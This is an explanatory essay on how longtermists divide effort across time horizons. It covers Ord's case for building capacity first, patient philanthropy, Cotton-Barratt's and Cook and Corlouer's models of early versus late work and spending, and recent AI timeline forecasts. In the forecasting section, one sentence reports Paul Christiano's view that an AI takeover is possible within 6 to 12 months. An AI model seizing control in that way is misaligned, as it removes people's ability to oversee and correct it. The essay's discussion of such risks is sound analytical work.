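# How longtermists divide effort between foundational, research and rapid-response work

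## The kinds of work and what "time horizon" means

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists pay special attention to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Examples include an engineered pandemic that kills everyone and a worldwide dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow. Longtermists who agree about which risks are worst can still disagree about what to do, because nobody knows how much time there is, and the available work can take anywhere from a week to a decade to have any effect.

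Longtermist work comes in roughly four kinds. The first is foundational writing, which means books and papers that establish how people think about a subject and why it matters, such as *The Precipice*, a 2020 book on existential risk by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord says many people who now work on the largest risks have told him the book inspired them to do so.

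Basic research aims at general understanding and has no immediate user. When researchers first tried to work out what the individual parts of a neural network compute, no regulator or product team was waiting for the answer.

Field-building means recruiting, training and organising people so that more work is done later. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe, about ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of "AI governance", and Ord did not know what he meant by the term. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for their advice.

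Rapid response is action begun within days or weeks of an event, by people who had prepared for it or were brought together to respond. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Jan Kulveit, who had been working on AI alignment in Oxford, helped launch Epidemic Forecasting, a research and policy group. *Case for emergency response teams* (2022), by Kulveit and Gavin Leech (who posts as "technicalities"), describes how the group's members advised legislators and international bodies.

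These kinds of work overlap. *The Precipice* contributed to field-building by bringing people into the field, and Epidemic Forecasting published research in leading journals. The kinds of work differ most clearly in their timing.

### Deadline, payoff delay and reaction time

People use "time horizon" for at least three different quantities, and a good deal of confusion follows.

The deadline is the date by which work on a risk must have had its effect. This date is unknown in advance and depends on the risk. The EA Forum's *Timing of existential risk mitigation* contrasts climate change, whose effects may be moderate soon and large later, with asteroid strikes, which are about equally likely in any year.

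The payoff delay is the time between starting a piece of work and its main effect. Ord puts it at about five years for a book. The author has to plan the book, find a publisher, write it and wait for it to come out, and then it takes a year or more for enough people to read it.

Reaction time is a property of an organisation. It covers noticing an event, understanding it, deciding and acting. For work that starts in response to an event, the three quantities fit together in one condition:

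reaction time + payoff delay < time from the event to the deadline

Suppose a writer sees early how serious COVID-19 is, starts a book on pandemic policy in March 2020, and has an outline within two weeks. Her reaction time is excellent, but by Ord's estimate the book won't have its effect until 2025. That is about four years too late to change how governments handled the first year of the pandemic, and starting a week sooner would not have helped. The book may well be in time, though, if her aim is to persuade governments to prepare for the next pandemic.

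The opposite failure is also possible. Suppose a group of modellers can produce a useful forecast in three days, but a committee drawn from several institutions needs two months to approve the project, and ministers will decide in three weeks. The payoff delay is short, but the reaction time is too long for the forecast to inform the decision.

AI forecasters also use "time horizon" to mean the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. This describes AI capability and is not directly related to when anyone's work produces benefits.

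### Sorting work by speed

Longtermists usually sort their projects by risk: AI in one column, pandemics in another, nuclear war in a third. Kulveit and Leech (2022), in *Hinges and crises*, proposed a table with a second dimension, the speed of the "OODA loop" that a project runs on. The letters stand for observe, orient, decide and act, a cycle that comes from military strategy. The top row holds work whose loop takes years or decades, and lower rows hold work on a scale of months, weeks or days. Filled in for two risks, such a table might read:

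| Speed of the loop | AI | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Years to decades | Found a field of AI governance | Develop vaccines that can be adapted to unknown viruses |
| Months | Draft a response to a planned AI law | Model which restrictions slow transmission |
| Days to weeks | Advise ministers on emergency rules after an accident | Review new papers for civil servants as they appear |

Projects in one column share subject knowledge. Someone who works on AI needs to understand AI whether the project lasts a decade or a weekend. Projects in one row share knowledge of how to work on a particular timescale. Kulveit and Leech give the example of emergency regulation, where a team that hopes to influence a government within days has to know how that government passes rules that quickly, whatever the danger.

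Epidemic Forecasting offers some support for the idea. Its main bottleneck was often a shortage of project managers, especially ones who could also do research. Kulveit and Leech add that the group worked only because its core members already knew each other, and that it would have done much better if they had trained together beforehand. These problems have little to do with viruses, and a team formed after an AI accident would probably have them too. Slow work has its own common skills, such as supervising doctoral students or judging grant applications for work that won't produce results for ten years.

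In 2022 the two thought that longtermists had concentrated on the slower work in the top row and had not developed the skills for the faster kinds, so they later proposed a standing emergency team.

The table combines two quantities, reaction time and payoff delay. Both must be short for a loop to take days, but a project can land in the top row if either is long. A philosopher may decide in an afternoon to write a book whose payoff is years away, while a ministry may take three years to decide to send a letter. Speeding up the ministry is an organisational problem, which is mostly not true of speeding up the book.

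### Expected value and diminishing returns

Deciding how to divide effort requires comparing slow, uncertain work with quick, modest work, usually by expected value, which is the size of a payoff multiplied by its probability. Suppose a research programme would do 100 units of good if it finished before a deadline and none if it finished later, and it has a 60% chance of finishing in time. Its expected value is 60. A quick policy project that would do 40 units of good and has a 95% chance of being in time has an expected value of 38. By this measure, a funder who could pay for only one team should pay for the research.

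A funder placing more than one team should compare marginal value, the good that one more team adds. Marginal value usually shrinks as teams are added (called diminishing returns), because the first teams take the most promising problems. Suppose each new team adds half as much as the previous team of its kind. Research teams then add 60, 30, 15 and 7.5 units, and policy teams add 38, 19 and 9.5. With five teams, the funder should take the largest numbers in turn (60, 38, 30, 19, 15), which puts three teams on research and two on policy. The total is 162 units, against about 116 if all five did research.

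In that division, the average research team does 35 units of good, but a fourth research team would add only 7.5. So a strong record of past research is weak evidence about where a funder should put the next team.

If the deadline is earlier, the research has only a 20% chance of finishing in time, while the policy project keeps its 95% chance. Successive research teams now add 20, 10 and 5 units, and the best division flips to three teams on policy and two on research. Some research is still worth doing, even though it will probably be too late.

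The result depends heavily on the assumption of halving. A young field may need several people before any of them gets much done. In that case, returns rise at first, and splitting a handful of teams between two fields could waste them all.

### When transformative AI might arrive

Many longtermists see the arrival of transformative AI as the most important deadline. Transformative AI is AI powerful enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. Ord picks this threshold because plans that mature after it are likely to be badly disrupted.

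A forecast of such a date is best given as a spread of probabilities, because a single year doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is 50% likely, and an 80% interval runs from the date with a 10% chance to the date with a 90% chance. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, thought in early 2026 that 2028 was the most likely single year for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But Ord points out that the same forecast gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then, and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years.

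The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has published newer forecasts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts an earlier milestone, the full automation of coding. Coding counts as fully automated when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

| Forecaster | Milestone | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
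|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually everything cognitive | 2027 | 2030 | after 2050 |
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | about 2029 | 2038 | about 2126 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Full automation of coding | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Full automation of coding | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
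| Lifland, August 2026 | Full automation of coding | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland worked on the same model as Kokotajlo and still left a 10% chance that coding would resist full automation until after 2070.

These forecasts change quickly. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August he moved it to November 2027. In November, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive in the group, had implied a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November.

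Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded by bringing their dates forward. They all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. The term means, roughly, AI that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much, so a planner who thinks a pause is possible should expect somewhat later dates.

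Other people read the same evidence differently. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The same post reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore cannot check the part of the case most relevant to whether the acceleration will last.

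Ramez Naam objects to the fast forecasts altogether. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI, and finds that the systems handle much shorter tasks in messy real work than benchmark trends suggest. He also finds that the length of task AI could do reliably inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than those trends predict. Naam and METR could both be right, because Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, and he measures the length of tasks, while METR measured the pace of progress.

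Ord's timeline remains among the longer ones. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded on 2 July 2026, he said transformative AI was likely a decade away, though this was four months before METR's report.

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

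Some forecasts badly underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September of that year. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of these in September 2026, and by October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

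This record does not justify bringing every current forecast forward by ten years. Todd attributes much of his own error to doubting in early 2025 that a recent speed-up would continue, and says he had corrected for this by the end of that year. Other forecasters have also moved their dates earlier. Most of the misses concern test scores and company revenue, while Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Ord counts AI as transformative if it could take over the world or if it has made half of all people permanently unemployable. The record gives a much better reason to bring forward forecasts of the first than of the second.

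## The case for building capacity first and acting later

People who expect a danger to arrive in a few decades can start work on it now, or first recruit, train and save so they can do more about it later. Ord argued for building capacity first in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), which describes five effects that make an hour of work worth more at one date than another. Nearsightedness favours waiting, while course setting, self-improvement, growth and serial depth favour starting early.

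Ord uses the term "nearsightedness" to mean that the further away a danger is, the less clearly we can see what will help against it. He imagines a woman who thinks AI is the largest existential risk and spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. She may later find that another risk mattered more, that she chose the wrong part of the AI problem, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that regulation would have helped more. Her choice was reasonable given what she knew, but she could have made a better-informed one by waiting.

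Course setting means finding out whether a group is heading in the right direction, and changing its direction if it isn't. Ord's example is a movement that trains specialists in one risk when it needs generalists. The sooner it switches to training generalists, the more of its later work benefits.

Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability that need little upkeep, such as a degree, better management or political influence. Someone who earns a degree at 22 has longer to use it than someone who earns it at 50. An organisation also improves itself when it becomes more efficient or less likely to collapse.

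Growth means using work now to get more work later. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruiting can grow a group faster, by 10% a year or more, because recruits bring in further recruits. This can continue until the group has reached most of the people who are easy to interest. Ord thought one early hour of recruiting could well lead to a hundred hours of work later. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or fall apart.

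Serial depth is the number of steps in a project that have to happen one after another, no matter how many people work on it. For example, builders can't put up the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth. If deep research works the same way, some of it has to start early. Ord was less certain of this effect than of the others, and the business examples he knew of justified a head start of a couple of years at most.

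Capacity building comes first because nearsightedness harms specific work much more than general work. Ten years of research on the wrong danger may leave almost nothing of use, but a movement with money, trained people and political contacts can turn to whatever danger proves most important. Ord therefore recommended shifting effort towards course setting, self-improvement and growth for the next decade, and towards research on specific risks in the decades after that.

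### How large Ord thought the effects were

Ord found it "quite plausible" that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He found it equally plausible that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much if done early. If both figures are relative to later research, an hour of recruiting in 2014 was worth about a hundred hours of research that year.

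A ratio that large would settle most disputes about priorities, but Ord based both figures on judgement rather than data. He described his account of the effects as qualitative and thought quantitative models might add a good deal.

Ord also allowed exceptions. Some early research shows whether a risk is real, or which part of it deserves attention. Some makes a subject academically respectable, which can bring in far more researchers than the movement could recruit itself. Donors and recruits may also drift away from a movement that spends many years on nothing concrete. Ord thought these cases fitted his view, because in each the early research improves the movement's direction or speeds up its growth.

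That reply preserves the argument but makes it somewhat less useful, because supporters of almost any early research project could say it builds credibility or attracts recruits. A funder who accepts the exceptions still has to judge which projects would do so, and Ord offered no test for that.

### How growth depends on the deadline

A group of 100 people that grows by 20% a year has about 173 members after three years and 619 after ten. At that rate, it takes about 25 years to grow a hundredfold, which is roughly how long Ord then expected to have before most of the risk from AI arrived. So his figure of a hundred later hours for each early hour was reasonable only if growth was fast and that risk was far away.

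Steady growth of 20% is itself optimistic. Many longtermists belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement, reports in *Building sustainable momentum* that the number of people engaging with its programmes rose by 20–25% in 2025, after moderate declines in the previous two years.

Recruiting also takes time away from research. Suppose that each year the 100 members either all recruit, and the group grows by 20%, or all do research, and it stays the same size. They want to finish as many person-years of research as possible before the deadline.

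| Time to deadline | Research throughout | Best plan | Research under the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 300 person-years | Never recruit | 300 person-years |
| 10 years | 1,000 | Recruit for 4 or 5 years, then do research | about 1,240 |
| 25 years | 2,500 | Recruit for 19 or 20 years, then do research | about 19,200 |

The break-even point is six years. With exactly six years left, the group can do 600 person-years of research by starting now, or it can recruit for one year and then have 120 people work for five years, which also comes to 600. With less time, recruiting first produces less research. With ten years, it produces about a quarter more, which is far from tenfold and could easily disappear if new members needed a year or two of training.

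This model leaves out nearsightedness, which would make later research better, and serial depth, which would make it harder to fit all the research into the last five years. It also assumes the group never runs out of willing recruits.

### Patient philanthropy

Supporters of patient philanthropy take the case for waiting furthest. They would invest money now and give it away years, decades or even centuries later. Benjamin Franklin did this when he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to be held for 200 years. By 1990 Boston's fund was worth $5 million and Philadelphia's $2.3 million.

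The economist Philip Trammell, working at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, developed the modern argument for acting later. He explains it in a podcast interview, Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...*. Most people would rather have a benefit now than later, so borrowers have to pay lenders to wait. Suppose helping someone will cost 4% more next year, and people also value their own wellbeing 2% less for each year they have to wait for it. Interest rates will then be about 6%. A donor who cares equally about wellbeing at every date can invest at 6% while the cost of helping rises by 4%, and so can do about 2% more good for each year they wait.

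That gain takes about 36 years to double what the donor can achieve. Over three years it comes to about 6%, which one good opportunity today could easily outweigh.

Trammell gives two further reasons to wait. The first is that later donors will know more. In 1820, for example, nobody could have paid for malaria nets, because nobody knew how malaria spread. He also doubts that the present is the moment when money can do the most good.

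#### How fast a patient donor should spend

Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, starts from a standard result about someone who spends a fixed budget alone. The best plan is to spend a constant fraction α of the remaining money each year:

α = (rγ − r + δ) / γ

Here r is the interest rate, δ is the rate at which the spender discounts the future, and γ measures how sharply returns diminish. If γ is 1, each doubling of a year's spending adds the same amount of good. The interest rate then has no effect and α equals δ, so a donor who discounts the future by 4% a year should spend 4% of the fund each year. A donor who doesn't discount the future has no best plan, because waiting longer is always better.

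Even a donor who cares equally about all generations has reasons to discount. A government might seize the fund (expropriation), or later managers might stop serving its purpose (value drift). Trammell looked briefly at long-lived foundations and religious orders and very tentatively estimated a combined rate of 0.5% a year, which implies that such institutions kept to their purpose for about 200 years. Some medieval orders that took vows of poverty owned palaces two centuries later. Islamic charitable trusts, called waqfs, came to own a sizeable share of the economy in Egypt and the Ottoman Empire before states took much of it.

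With a discount rate of 0.5% and γ equal to 1, a patient donor should spend 0.5% of the fund each year. *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* quotes Todd as guessing that the most patient longtermists would also spend perhaps 0.5% of their money a year, while others would spend 4%.

A patient donor may do best to spend nothing for a long time when less patient donors fund the same cause. Trammell (2024) models a cause funded by two donors, one more patient than the other. In the simplest outcome, the impatient donor pays for everything at first and the patient donor pays for everything later. If the patient donor gave early, the impatient one could spend less now and keep more for later. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell 2020) concludes that under standard assumptions, patient donors should invest most of their money in most circumstances.

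How long donors should wait depends on how much other money there is for their cause. In a reply to a reader of *The case for ignoring the world's current problems*, Trammell estimated about 50 years for a narrow cause with one other donor of the same size. For a donor who wants to raise human consumption in general, he estimated around a thousand years, but added that such a fund would probably not survive that long.

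Trammell's 2024 paper finds that the patient donor still gives after the impatient one when the goal is to reduce existential risk, even though nobody can prevent an extinction that has already happened. But this result concerns only the order in which they give. If reducing risk costs far less this year than it ever will again, both donors should spend their money this year. The length of the wait therefore depends on how the cost of reducing risk changes over time, and *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* concedes that no simple model or empirical finding settles this.

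#### Estimates and a real fund

Founders Pledge is an organisation that advises entrepreneurs on giving. Its paper *Investing to give* models a donor called Mary, who can give away $1 million now or invest it for ten years first. To compare the two options, the model multiplies the return on the investment by the chance that the money still goes to a good cause and by the change in how much good a dollar can do.

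Mary has a 70% chance of doing more good by investing, and on average she does nine times as much. The 90% interval runs from a tenth as much to almost 40 times as much. Shares have typically doubled in value over ten years, before inflation, so investment returns can't explain an average of nine. Most of the gain comes from experts who thought that donors might learn enough in a decade to find opportunities more than ten times as good. The estimate puts a number on Ord's point about nearsightedness, but it comes from a small survey whose limits Founders Pledge itself stresses.

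The model also leaves out spending on recruitment, which Founders Pledge thinks might return as much as the stock market or more. Trammell agrees that recruiting can count as investment, but only if the recruits also build for the future instead of spending everything at once. He adds that the easiest people to recruit are often those who would have done similar work anyway.

In 2021 Founders Pledge launched the Patient Philanthropy Fund with $1 million from donors including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn (Inside Philanthropy, 2021). Trammell sits on the fund's management committee. According to Founders Pledge's *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*, the fund is to become an independent charity once it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it has at least $10 million by then.

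Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* now holds about $3.25 million. Its web page lists one small grant a year, which keeps the fund's managers in practice. The largest grant was $5,393 (less than 0.2% of the fund), given to METR in September 2025 for work on measuring AI capabilities.

The managers are waiting for an extraordinary need or opportunity, and a severe crisis may not qualify. In 2020, Trammell thought COVID-19 probably did not qualify, because most of the damage would fall within a few years and governments were already willing to pay. He would release the money for a crisis with unusually long-lasting effects.

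He said in the interview that transformative AI could be such a case, and that anyone who expects it soon should see "a very important and fleeting opportunity for spending". AI might destroy the world that the fund was meant to help, or make it so rich that nobody needs the money. It might also raise investment returns and make property safer, which would favour saving, but he did not think this outweighed the case for spending. He found the choice unclear if transformative AI was more than about a decade away.

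Suppose that unspent money becomes useless once transformative AI arrives. A 50% chance of arrival within 12 years is then equivalent to a discount rate of about 6% a year, and a 50% chance within three years is equivalent to 23%. Under the spending formula, if γ is 1, a lone donor should spend that percentage of the fund each year, compared with 0.5% when drift and expropriation are the only risks.

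Money may also be less scarce later than those saving it expect. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (2025) describes many AI company staff who intend to give to effective altruist causes, and who could soon have far more to give if Anthropic sold shares to the public. A fund that had saved its money for a shortage would then find plenty of other donors.

### Which steps survive shorter forecasts

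Ord relied on a survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute of 174 experts. Their median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and the median among leading AI researchers was 2050. He concluded that most of the AI risk was 25 to 35 years away. He also thought the 22nd century might well hold more existential risk than the 21st.

His median date for transformative AI is now 2038, which has barely changed since 2014. But about 12 of the 26 years from 2014 to 2040 have passed, and so has the decade he set aside for building capacity. Even on his original schedule, work on specific risks should now take a larger share of effort. This shift would be much more urgent if the AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is right.

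Nearsightedness is now a weaker objection to research on AI. In 2014, researchers had to guess what dangerous AI would look like, but they can now run experiments on systems that may be only a few years away from it. Ord's argument for waiting is as strong as ever for dangers that remain far off, such as those of the 22nd century.

Course setting can still be worthwhile when little time is left, but it has to be shorter. Suppose a review of priorities would make all of a group's later work 20% more valuable, but the group has to stop other work during the review. With 25 years left, the review is worth doing if it takes less than about four years. With three years left, it has to take less than six months. The same is true of self-improvement. A month's training in how a government passes emergency rules may still be worthwhile, but a five-year doctorate may not be.

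Projects whose steps must be done one after another become more urgent to start as the deadline approaches, until too little time remains to finish them. A project with four consecutive one-year steps has to start immediately if the deadline is four years away. If the deadline is three years away, adding people won't get the project done in time, and they would do better to work on something shorter.

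A short deadline weakens the case for growth most, because compounding takes time. In the example above, recruiting just to add people is no longer worthwhile once the deadline is less than six years away. Hiring one person with a rare skill that a project needs this year can still be worthwhile, since that person may start helping within weeks.

Some people dispute that the movement built too much capacity. In 2026 a moderator of the EA Forum pointed readers to the Global Priorities Project's copy of Ord's essay and asked whether longtermists should have done more over the past decade to increase their funding, influence and community size. One reader replied that the movement still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems, and that people had repeatedly taken resources away from efforts that were growing well.

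Nobody knows the deadline, however, and a planner who counts only hours of work will still favour growth even when the deadline is probably close. Suppose the group of 100 thinks there is a 95% chance that it has three years and a 5% chance that it has 25. If it does research for three years and then, if the deadline hasn't come, switches to the best plan for the remaining 22, it can expect about 855 person-years of research. If it recruits from the start, it can expect about 958, even though there is a 95% chance that it will have done no research when the deadline arrives.

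Few people would take that gamble. In that sum, the 19,000th person-year of research has the same value as the first, but with diminishing returns the first is worth far more. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who worked with Ord at Oxford, based his reply on this point.

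## The case for preparing for early deadlines

If a danger arrives in five years, only people who start work before then can do anything about it. A danger that arrives in fifty years can receive attention throughout that time, much of it from people who are now children. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that early deadlines therefore deserve more effort than their probability alone would suggest. Suppose researchers will put 100 person-years into a problem if it comes early and 1,000 if it comes late. One more person-year adds 1% to the first total and 0.1% to the second. Because returns diminish, the extra year will probably achieve more if the problem comes early.

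Work with a distant payoff also has more time to go wrong, since another catastrophe or some unforeseen event may ruin it first.

Cotton-Barratt accepted Ord's reasons for building capacity, but he thought these two points might outweigh them. Early and late deadlines also call for different work. To prepare for a late one, someone might persuade students to consider careers in AI safety, which could take decades to pay off. To prepare for an early one, they would work directly on technical problems, such as how to give an AI system the right values. They might also have to guess what kind of AI will arrive, so that they have a solution in time for at least some cases.

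### Comparing early and late work

Cotton-Barratt split the future in two. In the early scenario, S (for "soon"), roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years of 2015. In the late scenario, L, it arrives in the 50 years after that. The value of one more unit of work on scenario X is the chance that X happens, multiplied by the chance that the extra unit solves the problem:

v(X) = p(X) × m(X)

To estimate m, he had to decide how the chance of success grows with the total amount of work, x. He assumed that it grows with the logarithm of x, because nobody knows even roughly how hard the problem is. Suppose it is equally likely to need 10 to 100 person-years, 100 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, or 10,000 to 100,000. Going from 10 to 100 person-years then raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points. Going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by another 25 points, but takes ten times as much work.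 In symbols, with a and k as constants:

chance of success = a + k × log(x)

gain from one more unit of work ≈ k / x

Some of today's work will turn out to be irrelevant, which is Ord's point about nearsightedness. Cotton-Barratt allowed for this with n(X), the usefulness of a unit of work done now compared with one done just before the AI arrives. He wrote r(X) for all the relevant work, past and future, that people will have done by the deadline. So m(X) = k × n(X) / r(X), and if k is the same in both scenarios, it cancels out of the comparison:

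v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)]

The constant k depends on how many orders of magnitude the difficulty might span. Even if the range were six orders of magnitude in one scenario and three in the other, the answer would change by only a factor of two.

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave Cotton-Barratt their estimates of the three ratios:

| Ratio | What it compares | Estimates | Median |
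|---|---|---|---|
| p(S)/p(L) | Chance of early arrival against late arrival | 0.17 to 1.7 (eight people) | 0.22 |
| n(S)/n(L) | Usefulness of today's work in each scenario | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| r(L)/r(S) | Total work on the late problem against the early one | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3. Extra work on the early scenario was therefore worth about three times as much as extra work on the late one, even though late arrival was between four and five times as likely.

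Using the lowest estimate of each ratio gives 0.12, which would make late work about eight times as valuable as early work. Using the highest estimates would make early work 153 times as valuable as late work. These results differ by a factor of more than a thousand, so the figure of 3.3 deserves little weight.

The finding that early work is better is more robust than any estimate of how much better it is. At the median probability, 19 of the 25 possible pairings of an estimate of n(S)/n(L) with an estimate of r(L)/r(S) favour early work. Five of the six exceptions use the same estimate, that the late problem will get only 1.4 times as much work as the early one. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether later generations will work on the late problem.

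Cotton-Barratt added that when the total work a problem will get, r, is uncertain, the right quantity to average is 1/r, and averaging r itself can mislead. If the late problem will get either 100 or 10,000 person-years, with equal probability, the average is 5,050, but an extra person-year is worth as much as it would be if the total were certain to be 198. Even a moderate chance that people will neglect the late problem therefore makes work on it now much more valuable.

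### When work attracts more work

The first model assumes that work done now has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt doubted this, so he built a second model in which work on a problem attracts more work, and the total grows exponentially until the deadline. Someone who adds 1% to the total today makes it 1% higher at every later date.

With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase always adds the same amount to the chance of success, so it no longer matters how far away the deadline is. What matters is how much work it takes to add 1%, and it takes less on a problem that people have mostly ignored. If h(X) is all the work done so far:

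v(S)/v(L) = [p(S)/p(L)] × [h(L)/h(S)]

The median estimate was that people had done three times as much work on the late problem. That gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes late work about one and a half times as valuable as early work. This model assumes that growth never levels off, which Cotton-Barratt thought unrealistic and too favourable to late work. He expected the truth to lie between the two models, and concluded that together they weakly support doing more work on early scenarios. He also concluded that work on late scenarios is useful mainly because it attracts more work.

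### The same models with newer forecasts

Cotton-Barratt's early period ends in 2035, but he said readers could move the cut-off without changing the structure of the model. The table below moves it as an illustration. It uses two forecasts from March 2026, keeps his medians for the other ratios, and counts every arrival after the cut-off as late.

| Forecast | Chance of early arrival | p(S)/p(L) | First model | Growth model |
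|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford researchers, 2015 | About 18% by 2035 (if by 2085 at all) | 0.22 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| Ord, 2026 | 10% by 2029 | 0.11 | 1.7 | 0.33 |
| Kokotajlo, 2026 | 50% by 2030 | 1 | 15 | 3 |

With those medians, the first model favours early work whenever the chance of an early arrival is above about 6%. The chance is higher than that even in Ord's fairly long forecast.

The tenfold ratio of total work may still be about right. If the total grows by 20% a year, it grows tenfold in about 13 years, the gap between deadlines in 2029 and 2042. The threefold ratio in the growth model is more doubtful, because so much safety research now studies existing AI systems. If people have done twice as much work on early scenarios as on late ones, Kokotajlo's forecast gives 0.5 instead of 3, and the growth model favours late work again.

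Both models also assume that the work will be ready in time, but a book started now would not be ready for a deadline in 2029.

### How fast funders should spend

A funder with a large sum also has to decide how much to spend each year. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled this choice. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, which is roughly human-level AI.) They imagined a single funder who controls all the money that effective altruists have earmarked for AI risk, and who wants to make it as likely as possible that AGI goes well. The simplest version of their model has three parts:

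yearly change in money = r × M − x

yearly change in research = x^η

chance of success if AGI arrives now = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(R − R₀)))

M is the money left, r is the rate at which it grows, and x is the year's spending. R is the research done so far, and η is below 1, so returns diminish. The third line is an S-shaped curve in which the chance of success barely rises at first, climbs steeply as research nears R₀, and then levels off. The constant l sets how steep the climb is. The funder looks for the spending plan with the highest average chance of success, weighting each year by the probability that AGI arrives in it.

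In the full model, the funder can also buy influence over AI developers. This influence loses half its value in less than three years and becomes more expensive as others compete for it. Doubling a year's research budget produces only 23% more research, and doubling the influence budget produces only 15% more influence.

Cook and Corlouer worked out the best average spending for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the fund each year:

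| Difficulty of making AGI safe | AGI 50% likely by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 25% | about 18% | about 15% |
| Medium | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
| Hard | about 35% | about 8% | about 5% |

They estimated that funders were then spending at most 3%.

A harder safety problem calls for faster spending if AGI is probably close, because there is no time to save, but slower spending if AGI is probably decades away, so that the fund can grow until it is large enough for extra spending to make a large difference. Spending fast does less good when the problem is hard, however. With a median AGI date of 2030, the best plan beats spending 4% a year by about 38% if safety is easy, but by only 12% if it is hard.

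The model has around 40 inputs, and Cook says he thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". When he replaced his best guesses with ranges, the best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year. Under a slightly more flexible plan, spending was about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These figures are much better to quote than 35% because they don't depend on one set of guesses. They are still roughly ten times the 0.5% that the most patient donors might spend.

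Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness is that it leaves out most research that the funder doesn't pay for. If others will do a great deal of that research, it hardly matters when the funder spends its money. The model also assumes that nobody can delay AGI.

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer also built a second version of their model, in which a movement saves up people, skills and trust and then uses them in a "crunch". The movement works hardest after the most likely date for AGI, because it keeps growing faster than the chance of AGI falls. A reader on the EA Forum asked whether such an odd result counts against the model. It is a reason to doubt the inputs, which set the movement's capacity to grow by 40% a year at first and 20% eventually. The curve for arrival dates also gives AGI almost no chance of arriving in the first few years,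 and Cook and Corlouer accept that a more realistic curve would mean spending more at the start.

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX soon gave another reason not to wait. In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer counted $32.3 billion of wealth among effective altruists. Just over half of it belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange went bankrupt the following month.

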